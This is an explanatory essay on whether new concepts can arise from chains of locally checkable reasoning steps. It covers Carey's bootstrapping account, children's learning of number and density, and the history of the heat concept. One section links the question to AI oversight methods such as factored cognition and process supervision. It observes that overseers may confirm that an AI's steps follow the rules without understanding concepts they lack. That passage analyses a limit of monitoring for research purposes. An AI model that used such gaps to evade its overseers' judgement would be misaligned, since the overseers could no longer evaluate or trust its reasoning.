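# Can new concepts emerge from chains of locally checkable reasoning steps?

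## What the question asks

A child who learns that lead is heavy gains a new belief by joining two ideas the child already had, lead and heaviness. Learning to tell weight from density requires a new idea. Many children begin with a single idea of heaviness that covers both, so they cannot form the thought that a log weighs more than a steel bolt but is less dense. Once they have separate ideas of weight and density, they can ask new questions, such as why the log floats and the bolt sinks.

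Psychologists, philosophers and historians of science have long disagreed about how people get from the one idea to the two. Part of their dispute is the narrower question of whether a new concept can come from a chain of small reasoning steps, each of which someone can check without seeing the whole, or whether it needs one mind to rework its own ideas over a long time. The answer matters to people who design ways of supervising AI systems, because several of their methods split reasoning into such steps.

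### Concepts and changes of concept

A concept is a unit of thought that a thinker can combine with others to form beliefs and draw inferences. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2000) describes concepts as roughly the size of single words, such as "animal", "alive", "heat" and "matter". Someone who has the concept of a mammal and learns that aardvarks are mammals can infer that aardvarks bear live young. Conceptual change is a change in which concepts a thinker has. Philosophers use the term "belief revision" for a change in what a thinker believes using the same concepts.

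In practice, it is hard to tell a different concept from a mistaken belief. Some preschool children insist that cars are alive. Carey argues that these children have a different concept of life, embedded in a different theory of animals and people, and that what they believe is true when stated in their own concepts. When they say "not alive", they don't distinguish between dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent, as adults do. An adult could instead take the children to be mistaken about cars, so the evidence for a different concept has to come from the same child answering in the same way across many different tasks, not from one odd remark.

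Concepts change in several ways. Galileo split a general notion of speed into average and instantaneous velocity, and he merged Aristotle's natural and violent motion into one concept of motion. Newton reanalysed weight, which had been a property of one object, as a relation between objects. Other new concepts extend an old one. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) gives the example of number, which at first covered only the positive integers and later included zero, fractions and negative numbers. The psychologist Michelene Chi keeps the term "conceptual change" for cases where a learner's existing ideas conflict with the new one, and counts the filling of gaps as enrichment. A wider use of the term is better for asking where new concepts come from, since a concept can be new to a thinker without contradicting the thinker's earlier ideas.

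The difficult cases involve local incommensurability, where some beliefs of one conceptual system cannot be stated in the concepts of another, though much else can. The word comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to scientific theories in 1962. One of Kuhn's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* recounts, is the sentence "planets orbit the sun". In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun is a planet and planets go around the earth, so a follower of Ptolemy would find the sentence incoherent, not just false. The same astronomer could still compare predictions with a Copernican about where Mars will be tonight. Kuhn later attributed the failure of translation to small groups of terms that depend on one another for their meaning,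 and he insisted that incommensurable theories can still be compared. A historian comes to understand the older system by learning its vocabulary as a second language.

### Two ways to check a step

A reasoning step is locally checkable if someone can judge it right or wrong from the step and its stated inputs alone. This judgement can rest on two different abilities.

A rule check establishes that a step follows a stated rule. Take the rule that one may replace letters by their given values and do the arithmetic:

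> D = W ÷ V, where W = 12 and V = 4.
> So D = 3.

Anyone who can divide can pass this step. A judgement check asks for more, namely that someone who understands the terms of the step finds it sound:

> This log weighs a thousand times as much as this steel bolt, yet the log floats and the bolt sinks.
> So weight alone does not determine whether an object floats.

Here the checker has to know what weight is and see that the comparison rules it out as the sole cause. A pupil with one undifferentiated idea of heaviness would struggle to do this. According to Carey's *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), such pupils cannot formulate any generalisation about which things sink and which float.

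A person who checks reasoning steps against rules is following what logicians call an "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines this as a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in finitely many steps and that a person could carry out with paper and pencil. The method "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity", so a clerk could verify ten thousand lines about D, W and V without knowing that D stands for density. Carey describes schoolchildren in nearly the same position. A pupil who can divide but lacks the concepts understands the formula for density only as "something equals something else divided by something". For that pupil, D is a placeholder, a symbol that someone can use according to rules before fully understanding what it means.

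People who fully understand the concepts also work this way much of the time. Leibniz observed in *Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* that in long pieces of reasoning we put signs in place of things and leave out what the signs mean, trusting that we could supply the explanation if we had to. The clerk could not supply it, so a successful rule check is no evidence that the checker, or anybody else, has the concept. Judgement checks are evidence of understanding, but a person who lacks the concept in which a step is stated cannot make one and can only defer to someone else or guess. Any claim that "every step was checked" leaves open which kind of check it was.

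### Four questions in one

The question about chains and concepts breaks into four, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

Can a chain of checked steps contain a new concept? Suppose somebody who already has the concept of density writes out the reasoning that leads from weighing and measuring to a law of floating. Every line may pass its check, but one of them introduces a new symbol. It matters whether that symbol only abbreviates what the earlier lines could already express or lets later lines state something the earlier ones could not. Mathematics is a natural place to look for an answer, because mathematicians write their definitions down.

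Whether a search limited to such steps could *find* the concept is a separate question. A finished derivation does not show how it was found. From any starting point, a great many steps are permissible and nearly all of them lead nowhere interesting. A worker who sees one step at a time may have no reason to prefer the useful one. The history of science offers limited help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* points out that Kuhn had to admit he had no idea how scientists in a crisis come up with their brilliant new ideas.

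A further issue is whether any single mind must hold the new concept. In 1900 Max Planck derived a law for the radiation of hot bodies by partly classical means. Over the next two and a half decades he and, mainly, others re-derived it at deeper levels, and it became central to quantum theory. Kuhn's later historical work makes it hard to maintain that Planck was a revolutionary in 1900, or saw himself as one. If he was not, a revolutionary concept can grow out of work whose author did not yet have it. This does not show that a concept can exist without any mind holding it, since physicists certainly held this one by the end. The bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck, whose work influenced Kuhn, went further and treated meaning as something a collective develops gradually and continuously.

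The last question is whether checking the steps shows that the concept is a good one. An episode retold in Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* suggests that it need not. Augustin Fresnel proposed a wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson, at first an opponent, showed that the theory entailed a white spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disk, which seemed absurd. Poisson's derivation was correct, but by itself it was, if anything, evidence against the theory. Then Fresnel demonstrated the spot, and French resistance collapsed. The experiment, rather than the derivation, showed that the theory deserved belief. Such evidence often takes much longer to arrive. Kuhn notes that until Kepler, the Copernican theory scarcely improved on Ptolemy's predictions of where the planets would be.

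A person could therefore consistently believe that a checkable chain can express any concept in physics, that no search by small steps would have found the important concepts, and that their value became clear only through decades of use.

### The restructuring view and the stepwise view

On the restructuring view, forming a new concept requires one mind to rework its own representations over a long period. The case for this view starts with the fact that concepts come in groups. Students learn "force" together with "mass" and "weight", by applying laws that involve all three. Carey argues that when children separate weight from density, they also bring solid objects, liquids and air together under one concept of matter, and revise their view of what is essential to being material. She holds that splits like this one, which produce incommensurability, never happen without such mergers elsewhere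 in the system. If she is right, one concept cannot change in this way while its neighbours stay the same.

If a chain of checked steps is to take a thinker from old concepts to new ones, some step must use the new concepts. A checker who has only the old concepts cannot judge that step, because those concepts are not enough to state it, while a checker who can judge it must already have acquired the new concepts some other way. In either case, checking the step does not help the thinker acquire them. Learning by testing hypotheses has the same problem, since learners cannot test a hypothesis they cannot state.

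Kuhn drew the strongest conclusion, that a transition between incommensurable theories "cannot be made a step at a time, forced by logic and neutral experience". He thought it must happen all at once, though not necessarily in an instant, or not at all. To reach Einstein's physics, he wrote, scientists had to shift the whole web of space, time, matter and force together. Carey's evidence points to a slower process. Kepler, Darwin and Maxwell each took years over the conceptual changes she discusses. She also reports that school curricula that present the target concepts in logical order, with formal statements and practice problems, have repeatedly not been enough to bring about the change.

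This is a serious case, but parts of it are weaker than they seem. Kuhn's remark is about how scientists come to *accept* a rival theory, and he had no comparable account of how a scientist first thinks of one. Kepler and the others took years, but their work could still have been a long series of small steps. The classroom failures involve pupils who must acquire the concept themselves, so they are evidence about how a mind acquires a concept, but only weak evidence about whether a chain of reasoning could contain one.

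A defender of the stepwise view can accept that concepts change in groups and still hold that small, separately checkable moves add up to the change. Because incommensurability is local, the two sides share many descriptions and can test many steps against them. Carey herself observes that scientists at the start of such an episode often describe the puzzling phenomena in concepts neutral between the old theory and the new. A thinker also doesn't have to understand every step when taking it, because placeholders can be used according to rules first and understood later. Carey's own account of learning, Quinian bootstrapping, in which linked placeholders gain meaning through analogy, thought experiment and induction, can be read as a list of such moves. The defender can also cite the philosopher Brad Wray, who argues that a change is revolutionary because it is thoroughgoing, and that it need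 not be abrupt.

A formal argument also supports this side. In 1992, the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that a conceptual system is a network of concepts and objects joined by links such as "is a kind of", "is a part of" and "is an instance of". He ranked the possible changes by how radical they are. Adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") is among the mildest. More radical changes include adding a concept, collapsing a distinction, and moving a whole branch, as Darwin did when he placed humans among the animals. The most radical change is to the principle that organises the tree, as when Darwin replaced classification by resemblance with classification by descent. Thagard claimed that piecemeal revision of beliefs could capture only the mildest changes. Bozdag and De Benedetto replied in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (2022) by defining two operations that work directly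 on the network. One adds material and restores consistency, and the other removes material. Combinations of these operations reproduce every kind of change Thagard ranked except the most radical. For example, moving a branch becomes a removal followed by an addition.

So a reorganisation that looks holistic can be described in parts, but it is less clear how much this helps the stepwise view. For simplicity, Bozdag and De Benedetto assume a fixed universe of concepts, so any "new" concept that enters the network was already in that universe. Their consistency test also applies to the whole hierarchy, so a checker who saw only the altered link could not carry it out. They have answered the objection that radical change cannot be *described* in steps, but not the questions of whether each step can be checked locally and where the new concept comes from.

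The two views disagree about the moves that give a placeholder its meaning. These include drawing an analogy between dots in a box and matter in a lump, and generalizing from a few cases to all of them, neither of which is a deduction. Defenders of the stepwise view can answer the argument about crossing if a competent person can judge such a move from its stated inputs, but not if the move looks arbitrary until someone has the whole model in mind.

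### Why the question arises for AI oversight

Some people have proposed supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to judge directly by dividing the tasks up. In factored cognition, a hard task is split into small ones done by workers who each see only their own part. Ought, the research organisation behind *Factored Cognition*, set out to learn how far one can get with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from workers "who don't know the big picture". The idealised limit is HCH, an endless tree of short-lived human consultants. Part of the motive is that records of people doing small explicit tasks give a machine learning system something to imitate. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) distinguishes factored cognition from process supervision, in which the parts form a sequence and later steps depend on earlier ones. Both approaches assume that overseers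 who can vouch for every part may trust the whole. Conceptual change threatens that assumption in two ways. If workers who see only fragments cannot form a new concept between them, a factored system can solve only problems that are solvable with the concepts its workers already had. And if an AI system reasons with a concept that its overseers lack, they may still be able to confirm that each step obeys the rules, as the clerk does with D, W and V, but have no way to judge whether the step makes sense.

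## How children come to understand counting

Children who are starting to count are roughly like the clerk who verifies formulas without knowing what D stands for. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* gives the example of Emma, who is two and a half and correctly counts her crackers, "One, two, three." When her father asks for two of them, she hands him all three. Emma does not yet know what "two" means, even though she says the words in the right order and gives each cracker exactly one word, so someone who checked her counting against the rules would pass every step.

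By about age six, children typically understand that adding one object to a set always takes them to the next number word. The underlying idea is the successor function, which takes every whole number n to the next number, n + 1. Counting is a good test case for theories of concept formation because psychologists can state exactly what the new concept is and what the child's earlier ideas lack.

### What infants start with

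Infants have a rough sense of how many things they are looking at. Carey describes an experiment in which Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-olds one array of dots after another until they got bored, and then changed the number of dots. The infants could tell eight dots from sixteen and sixteen from thirty-two, but not eight from twelve or sixteen from twenty-four, so their ability to tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them.

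Infants also keep track of individual objects, using one mental symbol for each. If they watch someone put three objects into a box that they can reach into but not see into, they search until they have found three. If four objects go in, infants who have taken out only one do not keep looking for the rest. The rough sense of quantity easily distinguishes four from one, so infants cannot be relying on it here.

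Language gives children a third resource. English marks the difference between one thing and several ("a dog", "dogs"), and some languages have further forms for exactly two or exactly three. Some Slovenian dialects have a form for two and others lack it. *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) reports that children who grow up with the form learn the words "one" and "two" sooner, although both groups get similar amounts of counting practice.

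None of these can represent exactly ten. The rough sense of quantity does not distinguish ten from eleven, and because it has no symbol for exactly one, it cannot represent "one more". Object tracking works only up to three or four objects, and even then it represents each object without a symbol for how many there are. Grammar does not reach ten because no language has a special grammatical form for five or any higher number. Carey concludes that children who come to understand counting gain expressive power, meaning that they can form thoughts their earlier ideas could not express.

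### The stages and the tests

Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel proposed the main alternative in 1978. On their view, children have the principles of counting from the start in a non-verbal form, and only need to learn which words go with them. A child who can recite the list of number words should then be close to understanding it, but children take a long time to get from reciting to understanding.

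American middle-class children learn to recite the number words up to about "ten" soon after their second birthday. At first they know the meaning only of "one". If an adult asks them for two pennies, or five, they grab a bunch, which is no bigger for "five" than for "two". Six to nine months later they learn "two", and over the following months "three" and sometimes "four". Psychologists call children at this stage subset-knowers, because they know the meanings of only some of the words they can recite. Then, usually between three and a half and four, children stop learning the words one by one and can produce any number they can count to. Psychologists call them cardinal-principle-knowers, after the principle that the last word of a correct count gives the size of the set. Carey reports similar stages in every culture that psychologists have studied, though children in China and Japan,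 whose languages do not mark the plural, reach the first stage several months later.

Le Corre and Carey (2007), in *One, two, three, four, nothing more*, used the standard test, give-a-number, with 116 three- to five-year-olds. The experimenter put out a container of small plastic animals and asked for one. After each success she raised the number by one, and after each failure she lowered it by one. By the study's criterion, children knew "two" if they gave two animals on at least two-thirds of the requests for two and gave two no more than half as often when she asked for other numbers. The second condition excludes children who hand over two animals whatever the request. Le Corre and Carey classified children who succeeded up to six as cardinal-principle-knowers.

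In a second experiment, 63 two- and three-year-olds looked at cards with one to eight stickers and answered the question "What's on this card?" The children in the two experiments fell into the following groups, excluding two in the second who did not know even "one".

| Highest level reached | Give-a-number: children, mean age | Card task: children, mean age |
|---|---|---|
| "one" | 6, 3 years 9 months | 24, 2 years 7 months |
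| "two" | 14, 3 years 8 months | 18, 3 years 1 month |
| "three" | 18, 3 years 7 months | 9, 3 years 5 months |
| "four" | 7, 3 years 6 months | 3, 3 years 2 months |
| how counting works | 71, 4 years 4 months | 7, 3 years 8 months |

Among the subset-knowers in the first experiment, age falls slightly as the level rises, because no child under three took part and the "one"-knowers were therefore older than usual for that level. The second experiment included younger children, and their ages mostly rise with the level. Both experiments compare different children at different levels rather than following the same children from level to level.

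Defenders of innate counting principles had objected that a child might understand counting and still fail give-a-number because the task is hard. Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues (2005), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, answered this by also giving two- to four-year-olds easier tasks. On one of these, a card task, the children performed at essentially the same level as on give-a-number. Their errors also show a pattern that clumsiness does not explain. When cardinal-principle-knowers count the set they have handed over and find it wrong, they add or remove objects as needed. Subset-knowers almost always add more, even if they have just counted six and the experimenter wanted four.

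The give-a-number test is noisier for individual children than the neat stages suggest. In *Introducing Mr. Three*, 129 children took the test after a training session on sets of three. Only eight of them, or 6 per cent, qualified as knowing "three" or more. Compared with their results before the training, 18 children had moved up and 24 had moved down. Children are unlikely to forget a number word within a single study, so most of this movement is probably measurement error. Still, a short course of examples evidently does not teach most children the next number.

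Le Corre and Carey also asked whether the rough sense of quantity supplies the meanings of the larger number words. They showed children up to ten circles for one second, too briefly to count comfortably, and asked them to guess the number. Subset-knowers gave no larger numbers for ten circles than for six. Neither did 30 of the 71 cardinal-principle-knowers, who were on average five months younger than the other 41. These 30 children could count out six animals on request but had not yet connected "six" or "ten" with what that many things look like, so they probably had not learned to count by attaching number words to approximate quantities.

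### Bootstrapping, step by step

Carey's explanation is Quinian bootstrapping, which she names after the philosopher W. V. Quine. She concedes that the metaphor is puzzling, since nobody can pull themselves up by their own bootstraps, but keeps it because many have argued that this kind of learning is impossible too. An adult could approve every step of the process, but only by using the concept whose origin is in question. The relevant test of the stepwise view is whether a checker with no more number concepts than the child could approve every step.

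Children begin by memorising the count list and the routine of pointing to one object per word. At this point "one, two, three, four" has no more numerical meaning for them than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". The words are placeholders whose only content is their order. Rules are enough to check every step at this stage, such as whether "four" came after "three" and whether each object got exactly one word.

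Next, over a year or more, the child learns the meanings of the first few number words. On Carey's account, the child stores a model of a small set in long-term memory, such as one finger and another finger, and links it to "two". The word then applies to any set whose members pair off with the model with none left over. Checking this step takes a judgement check, because the checker has to understand how a word can describe a set. But the check is local and doesn't require the concept of ten. Anyone who can think "this one, that one, and no more" can tell whether "two" describes the crackers on a plate.

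The child now has two orderings with no obvious connection, the order of words in a recited list and the order of sets in which each has one more object than the last. Carey calls the comparison between them "a wild analogy". Once somebody has proposed it, a checker can go through it pair by pair. "Two" comes after "one", and two crackers are one cracker and another. "Three" comes after "two", and three crackers are two crackers and another. Each pair passes a judgement check using ideas the child already has. But these checks give no particular reason to compare the two orderings in the first place. The alphabet has a fixed order too, and C does not mean three.

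From these few cases the child generalises to the whole list: if a number word refers to a set of a certain size, the next word refers to a set with one more. Carey treats this step as an induction. A deductive rule check would reject it, because three cases do not entail a claim about all cases, and a judgement check could at most find it reasonable. Rips (2008) argues that even this is too generous, because the induction does not settle which of several very different systems the words belong to. If the list ran in a circle, like the hours on a clock, with "one" following "twelve", a child who had got as far as "four" would have exactly the same evidence. Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, defend the induction against this line of criticism, and any generalisation from a few cases does leave alternatives open. But the objection matters more for a local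 checker than for a child. The child goes on to hear the rest of the list and to hear adults say "five" of five things, whereas a local checker sees only the step and its stated inputs, so it cannot rule out the circle.

The induction favours the stepwise view in one respect, because its conclusion mentions only words, sets, "next" and "one more", all of which the child already has. The argument that a checker must possess the new concept to judge the step that introduces it therefore does not apply here, at least not in its simple form. But a critic can then ask whether anything new has appeared, and some philosophers charge that the account is circular. Carey replies that the infant's systems contain numerical information only in the way they operate, for instance when an infant matches remembered objects one to one against objects in a box. Number words let the child state that information.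 She denies that the process defines "seven" in terms that an infant already has.

### Counting correctly before understanding why

Carey originally proposed that children make the induction when they become cardinal-principle-knowers. The apparent suddenness of that change also struck others, including Piantadosi (2012), whose computer model addresses it. If Carey's account is right, a child who has just begun to pass the give-a-number task should know that adding one object means moving to the next number word.

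Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 cardinal-principle-knowers. These children often could not say which of two numbers from their own count list was greater, and often did not know that successive numbers differ by one. In a typical test, the experimenter says that there are four frogs in a box, visibly adds one, and asks whether there are now five or six. The question is very easy for anyone who has the successor function. Subset-knowers cannot answer such questions, and according to Carey and Barner, about half of young cardinal-principle-knowers fail them too.

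Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, found that children extend the successor function to all numbers only years after they learn to count accurately. Carey and Barner put the age at about five and a half, one or two years after children become cardinal-principle-knowers. *Starting small*, by Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues, describes children's knowledge in between as piecemeal. A child may know that one more than four is five without knowing that the same rule holds for every number.

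Children who can count may also not fully understand equality. Carey and Barner recount an experiment in which children shared out 15 sweets equally among three recipients, counted one recipient's share, and then had to say how many the others had. Most five-year-olds succeeded, but four-year-olds failed, although they were old enough to be competent counters. The younger children had dealt out the sweets one at a time to each recipient in turn, without realising that this guarantees equal numbers.

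So a child can pass give-a-number without having the concept the test seemed to reveal. Counting out six animals may be a more elaborate version of what Emma does with her crackers. The child may have learned only to stop at the requested word and hand over whatever is on the table. This weakens the claim that children make a single inductive leap at around four. It weakens the broader idea of bootstrapping less, because the period in which children use the words without understanding them is, if anything, longer than Carey supposed.

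She and Barner revised the account accordingly and now describe two phases. Children first learn exact meanings for the smallest number words by associating them with small sets. Later they discover the logic of counting by counting again and again, which creates "a workspace in which children can learn relations between numbers, objects, and sets". She and Barner leave open whether becoming a cardinal-principle-knower involves any insight or is just the mastery of one more blind procedure, but they do think it matters for later learning. When researchers trained children on the successor function, cardinal-principle-knowers improved, while subset-knowers who had started with the same scores did not.

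Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, rejects the thesis that counting is central to number and instead traces number concepts to learning a natural language. The Slovenian result fits her view for the smallest numbers. It is harder to see how a child could learn the concept of exactly 26 from grammar alone, and the training result suggests that skill with the count list contributes separately.

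In Carey and Barner's description, each step of a count requires knowing the last word spoken, knowing the next one, and moving on by one object. The step from "twenty-five" to "twenty-six" is no harder in kind than the step from "two" to "three". Someone could verify a count of 26 sheep just by checking that each step followed the rules, and the result would be an exact quantity that infants cannot represent. This chain of steps gives the right answer whether or not the person counting understands why it works, and children seem to spend a year or two counting without that understanding.

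### What one child's learning can show

These studies are good evidence that this concept forms slowly in a single mind. Children take more than three years to get from reciting the list to understanding that it applies without limit. Short training rarely speeds them up, and Carey points out that adults cannot simply tell a child what "five" means, because the child lacks the ideas needed to understand the explanation.

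Newer findings suggest that children gradually learn separate facts (one more than four is five, one more than five is six) and then generalise, rather than reworking everything at once. Defenders of the stepwise view can count this as support, but defenders of the restructuring view can reply that a single child had to accumulate the facts before generalising from them. None of these experiments can decide between the two views, because none divides the learning among several children. Nobody has tested what would happen if one child knew the list of number words, another knew the small numbers, and the two could communicate only by passing notes.

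The larger limitation is that adults give children a ready-made count list. Sarnecka, in *Learning to Represent Exact Numbers*, treats exact numbers as something people invented and each child then acquires over months or years. The child does not have to come up with the idea of a list of words in a fixed order, or of pairing the words with objects. Adults also correct the child's mistakes, and the child can find the analogy between the next word and one more object because earlier generations built the list to fit it. Scientists such as Kepler, Darwin and Maxwell had to propose their own placeholders, with no assurance that they stood for anything.

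Children who gain access to language late provide evidence of how much children depend on what adults supply. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* analysed give-a-number results from 145 children who had early or late access to English or American Sign Language, and found that those with late access represented small quantities less well. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that language helps to establish the first small numbers.

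The people who invented counting seem to have worked in the opposite order from children. Carey and Barner argue that counting systems grew out of tallies, in which people matched the things they wanted to count one to one with beads, stones or parts of the body. Someone who tallied along the body in a fixed order could tell that two tallies were equal if both ended at the elbow. People who tallied therefore used from the start the principle that today's four-year-olds miss when they share out sweets. The words for the stopping points could then become number words. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand" and the word for twenty as "feet-be-finish". Anyone standing nearby could check that each step of a tally followed the rules, and the number words probably took many people and several generations to develop. Studying children cannot settle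 whether any one of those people had to understand the whole system before it could work.

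## How children and students rebuild their ideas of matter and heat

Children have their own idea of what makes things heavy before anyone teaches them about weight, whereas they have no earlier idea of exact number to give up when they learn to count. Their idea of heaviness serves them well in daily life, but many are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs 0 grams. In *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, over half of the six-year-olds initially claimed that small pieces of matter weigh nothing.

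Carey traces this to the child's single idea of heaviness, though an adult would take it for a mistake about Styrofoam. She calls the idea "degree of heaviness," and it depends largely on how heavy an object feels. The child can feel a large piece of Styrofoam press on the hand but not a small one, so it makes sense to the child that something with weight can be cut into pieces that weigh nothing.

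### Why weight cannot change alone

Weight is an extensive quantity, meaning that it adds up. Two identical bolts weigh twice as much as one. Density is an intensive quantity, which stays the same however many bolts one puts together, because weight and volume grow in step:

> (W + W) ÷ (V + V) = W ÷ V

Children's early concept of degree of heaviness does not consistently behave like either weight or density. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2015) recount a classic study in which Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder described how children construct an extensive concept of weight and separate it from density. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, concluded that the two concepts do become separate during development, and that it makes sense to see children's concepts as part of theory-like structures.

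To believe that an object's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, however small, a child has to think that even parts too small to feel weigh something. That requires thinking of matter as stuff that is still there when nobody can detect it. But young children count something as physically real if they can perceive it and it acts on other things. They do not distinguish air from nothing, and some say that shadows are still there in the dark but we can't see them. The adult idea, that matter is whatever has weight and takes up space, includes air and excludes shadows. However, a child who still thinks of weight as felt heaviness cannot use it as the mark of matter, because a crumb would not count. So a change in the child's idea of weight and a change in the child's idea of matter each seem to require the other to happen first.

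Children's ideas about matter are also linked to their ideas about number. In 2005 Carol Smith, Gregg Solomon and Carey interviewed pupils in the third to sixth grades about dividing numbers and dividing matter. They asked, for example, whether there are numbers between 0 and 1, and whether halving a number again and again ever produces 0. In Carey's summary, children who think only of the counting numbers do not yet treat matter as continuous or weight as extensive, whereas children who understand that number is infinitely divisible do both. This correlation doesn't show which idea comes first, and Carey thinks each constrains the other. A limited idea of number could hold a child back because, if nothing lies between 0 and 1, a crumb that weighs less than 1 gram has to weigh 0.

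This mutual dependence is the best evidence in this area for the restructuring view. It does not show that the ideas must all change at once, since a child might improve each a little at a time, using the partly improved version of one to work on the next. Smith has designed a series of lessons intended to help children do this.

### What a pupil can check in Smith's lessons

The lessons begin with facts that pupils can state in the concepts they already have. For one material, for instance, the reading on a scale goes up in proportion to the size of the piece. Then comes a grain of rice. Pupils claim that one grain weighs 0 grams, but they can see that 50 grains have a measurable weight. If each grain weighs w grams, then:

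> 50 × w is more than 0.
> So w is more than 0.

Anyone who can multiply can check this, but it assumes that weights add up. A pupil who uses "weight" to mean felt heaviness has no reason to accept that, since a heap can feel heavy even though the pupil can't feel the weight of any single grain. Readings on a scale do add up, and pupils modelled weight with whole-number arithmetic in earlier lessons. So only a pupil who has already begun to use "weight" for what the scale measures has to accept the contradiction. Smith later has pupils weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance, so they can learn that an ordinary scale may read zero only because it is too coarse.

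A different experiment with rice avoids the assumption. In *Young children learn equally from real and thought experiments*, some six-year-olds saw a single grain topple a card balanced on a narrow support, and others only imagined it. The children who imagined it predicted the outcome accurately, and the two groups learned equally. The reasoning is that anything that tips a balanced card must weigh something, which a child can judge with the old idea of heaviness.

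Finding a contradiction is often not enough to make people revise their beliefs. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev studied 575 people, who produced inconsistent beliefs during the experiment but did not spontaneously revise them. Someone could check that two of their statements conflict without knowing which one to give up.

The next part of Smith's lessons uses drawings of equal-sized boxes with dots spread evenly among them. Pupils first study the drawings for their own sake, and discover that any two of the numbers (dots, boxes, dots per box) give the third. Then they let boxes stand for volume and dots for weight. With made-up numbers, a block of wood, a steel bolt and some water might look like this:

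| | Boxes | Dots | Dots per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Steel | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Water | 10 | 20 | 2 |

The wood has more dots than the steel but fewer per box, a thought that a child with a single idea of heaviness could not form. Pupils then find that an object floats if it has fewer dots per box than the liquid. They can also work out what fraction of a floating object will be under the surface by dividing its dots per box by the liquid's, which gives one half for the wood here.

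The formula D = W/V is still a placeholder at the start of this work, because the pupil reads W as degree of heaviness and usually has no concept of volume. But the pupil can see that 12 dots in 2 boxes make 6 per box without understanding weight, volume or density. This check is better than the clerk's blind rule check, because the pupil understands what dots and boxes are.

The difficult step is letting the dots stand for weight. It doesn't follow from anything earlier, and a pupil can't tell from the step alone whether it is a good idea or an arbitrary one. The pupil can only find out by using it for a while and seeing whether it predicts what sinks. Carey describes this as many rounds of mapping between the drawings and the physical objects, in which each clarifies the other. So the pupil can check most of the steps using the old concepts, but can't check the decisive one locally and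 has to test it by its results. Smith already knew what density was when she chose boxes and dots.

### Heat and temperature

Nobody in seventeenth-century Florence could do for heat what Smith did for matter. The members of the Accademia del Cimento, an experimental society, built thermometers and used them to study how hot and cold bodies affect other things. Marianne Wiser and Carey argued in 1983 that the experimenters' concept of "degree of heat" did not distinguish, as later physicists do, how hot a body is (its temperature, which is intensive) from how much heat it contains or gives off (which is extensive). The experimenters thought of a fire or a block of ice as a source that acts on a recipient. Carey treats degree of heat as the closest historical parallel to the child's degree of heaviness.

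In the middle of the eighteenth century, the Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature, partly because of how ice melts. If a well-stirred pot of ice and water stands over a steady fire, its temperature hardly rises until the ice has gone. Yet melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming a kilogram of water by 80 degrees Celsius. Black also noticed that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by the same number of degrees.

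One of the Florentines could have checked every observation here. The fire is burning, there is still ice in the pot, and the thermometer is steady. But he could not have written down the conclusion that heat is entering the pot without raising its temperature. In his terms, the ice would be receiving more degree of heat without getting any hotter, which sounds like a contradiction. As with the rice, someone using the old concepts could find the problem but could not state the solution.

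The thermometer measures temperature, but using it did not give people the missing concept. For about a century between the Florentine experiments and Black's work, people could read a thermometer correctly and agree on the reading without agreeing on what it measured. This counts against the more optimistic stepwise view that enough careful measurement will eventually clarify the concepts. It is weaker evidence that the new distinction had to come from a single person, since several people contributed to much of that century's work on heat before it reached Black.

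### Does the learner's own mental control matter?

If conceptual change takes sustained work in one mind, people who are better at controlling their thinking should make more progress. Psychologists call these control skills executive function, which includes working memory (keeping information in mind while using it), inhibition (holding back a habitual response) and shifting (switching between rules or points of view). The most detailed studies concern biology rather than physics, but the change has a similar form. Young children equate life with activity, so they think the sun is alive and plants are not. Later they come to think of food, air and water as keeping a body going, and of death as the body breaking down. They then distinguish dead things from inanimate ones and group animals and plants together as living things.

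One four-year-old found it funny that statues are not alive and yet we can see them, because Grandpa was not alive and she couldn't see him any more. To find this funny, she had to keep both cases in mind and notice that they clashed. Zaitchik, Iqbal and Carey (2014), in *The Effect of Executive Function on Biological Reasoning in Young Children*, recount the episode and test whether such skills matter. They interviewed 79 children aged five to seven about life, death and the parts of the body, and had them play computer games. In one game, hearts and flowers appeared in random order, and the child pressed the button on the same side as a heart but on the opposite side from a flower.

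Children who did better at the games gave more mature answers about biology, with a correlation of 0.52, though much of this was due to age. With age and vocabulary controlled for, a child who scored one standard deviation higher on the games scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on biology. Zaitchik and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this modest effect. Executive function may help children build the new theory, or it may help them express it in an interview by holding back the old answers.

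Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues (2020), in *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction*, repeated the test with 83 five- and six-year-olds and measured more abilities. The figures below show how many standard deviations higher a child's biology score was if the child scored one standard deviation higher on that measure and the same on all the others.

| Measure | Difference in biology score |
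|---|---|
| Factual knowledge and vocabulary | 0.43 |
| Naming animals and foods (self-directed shifting) | 0.30 |
| Button games (shifting and inhibition on cue) | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.08 |
| Working memory | −0.06 |
| Picture puzzles (fluid intelligence) | −0.10 |

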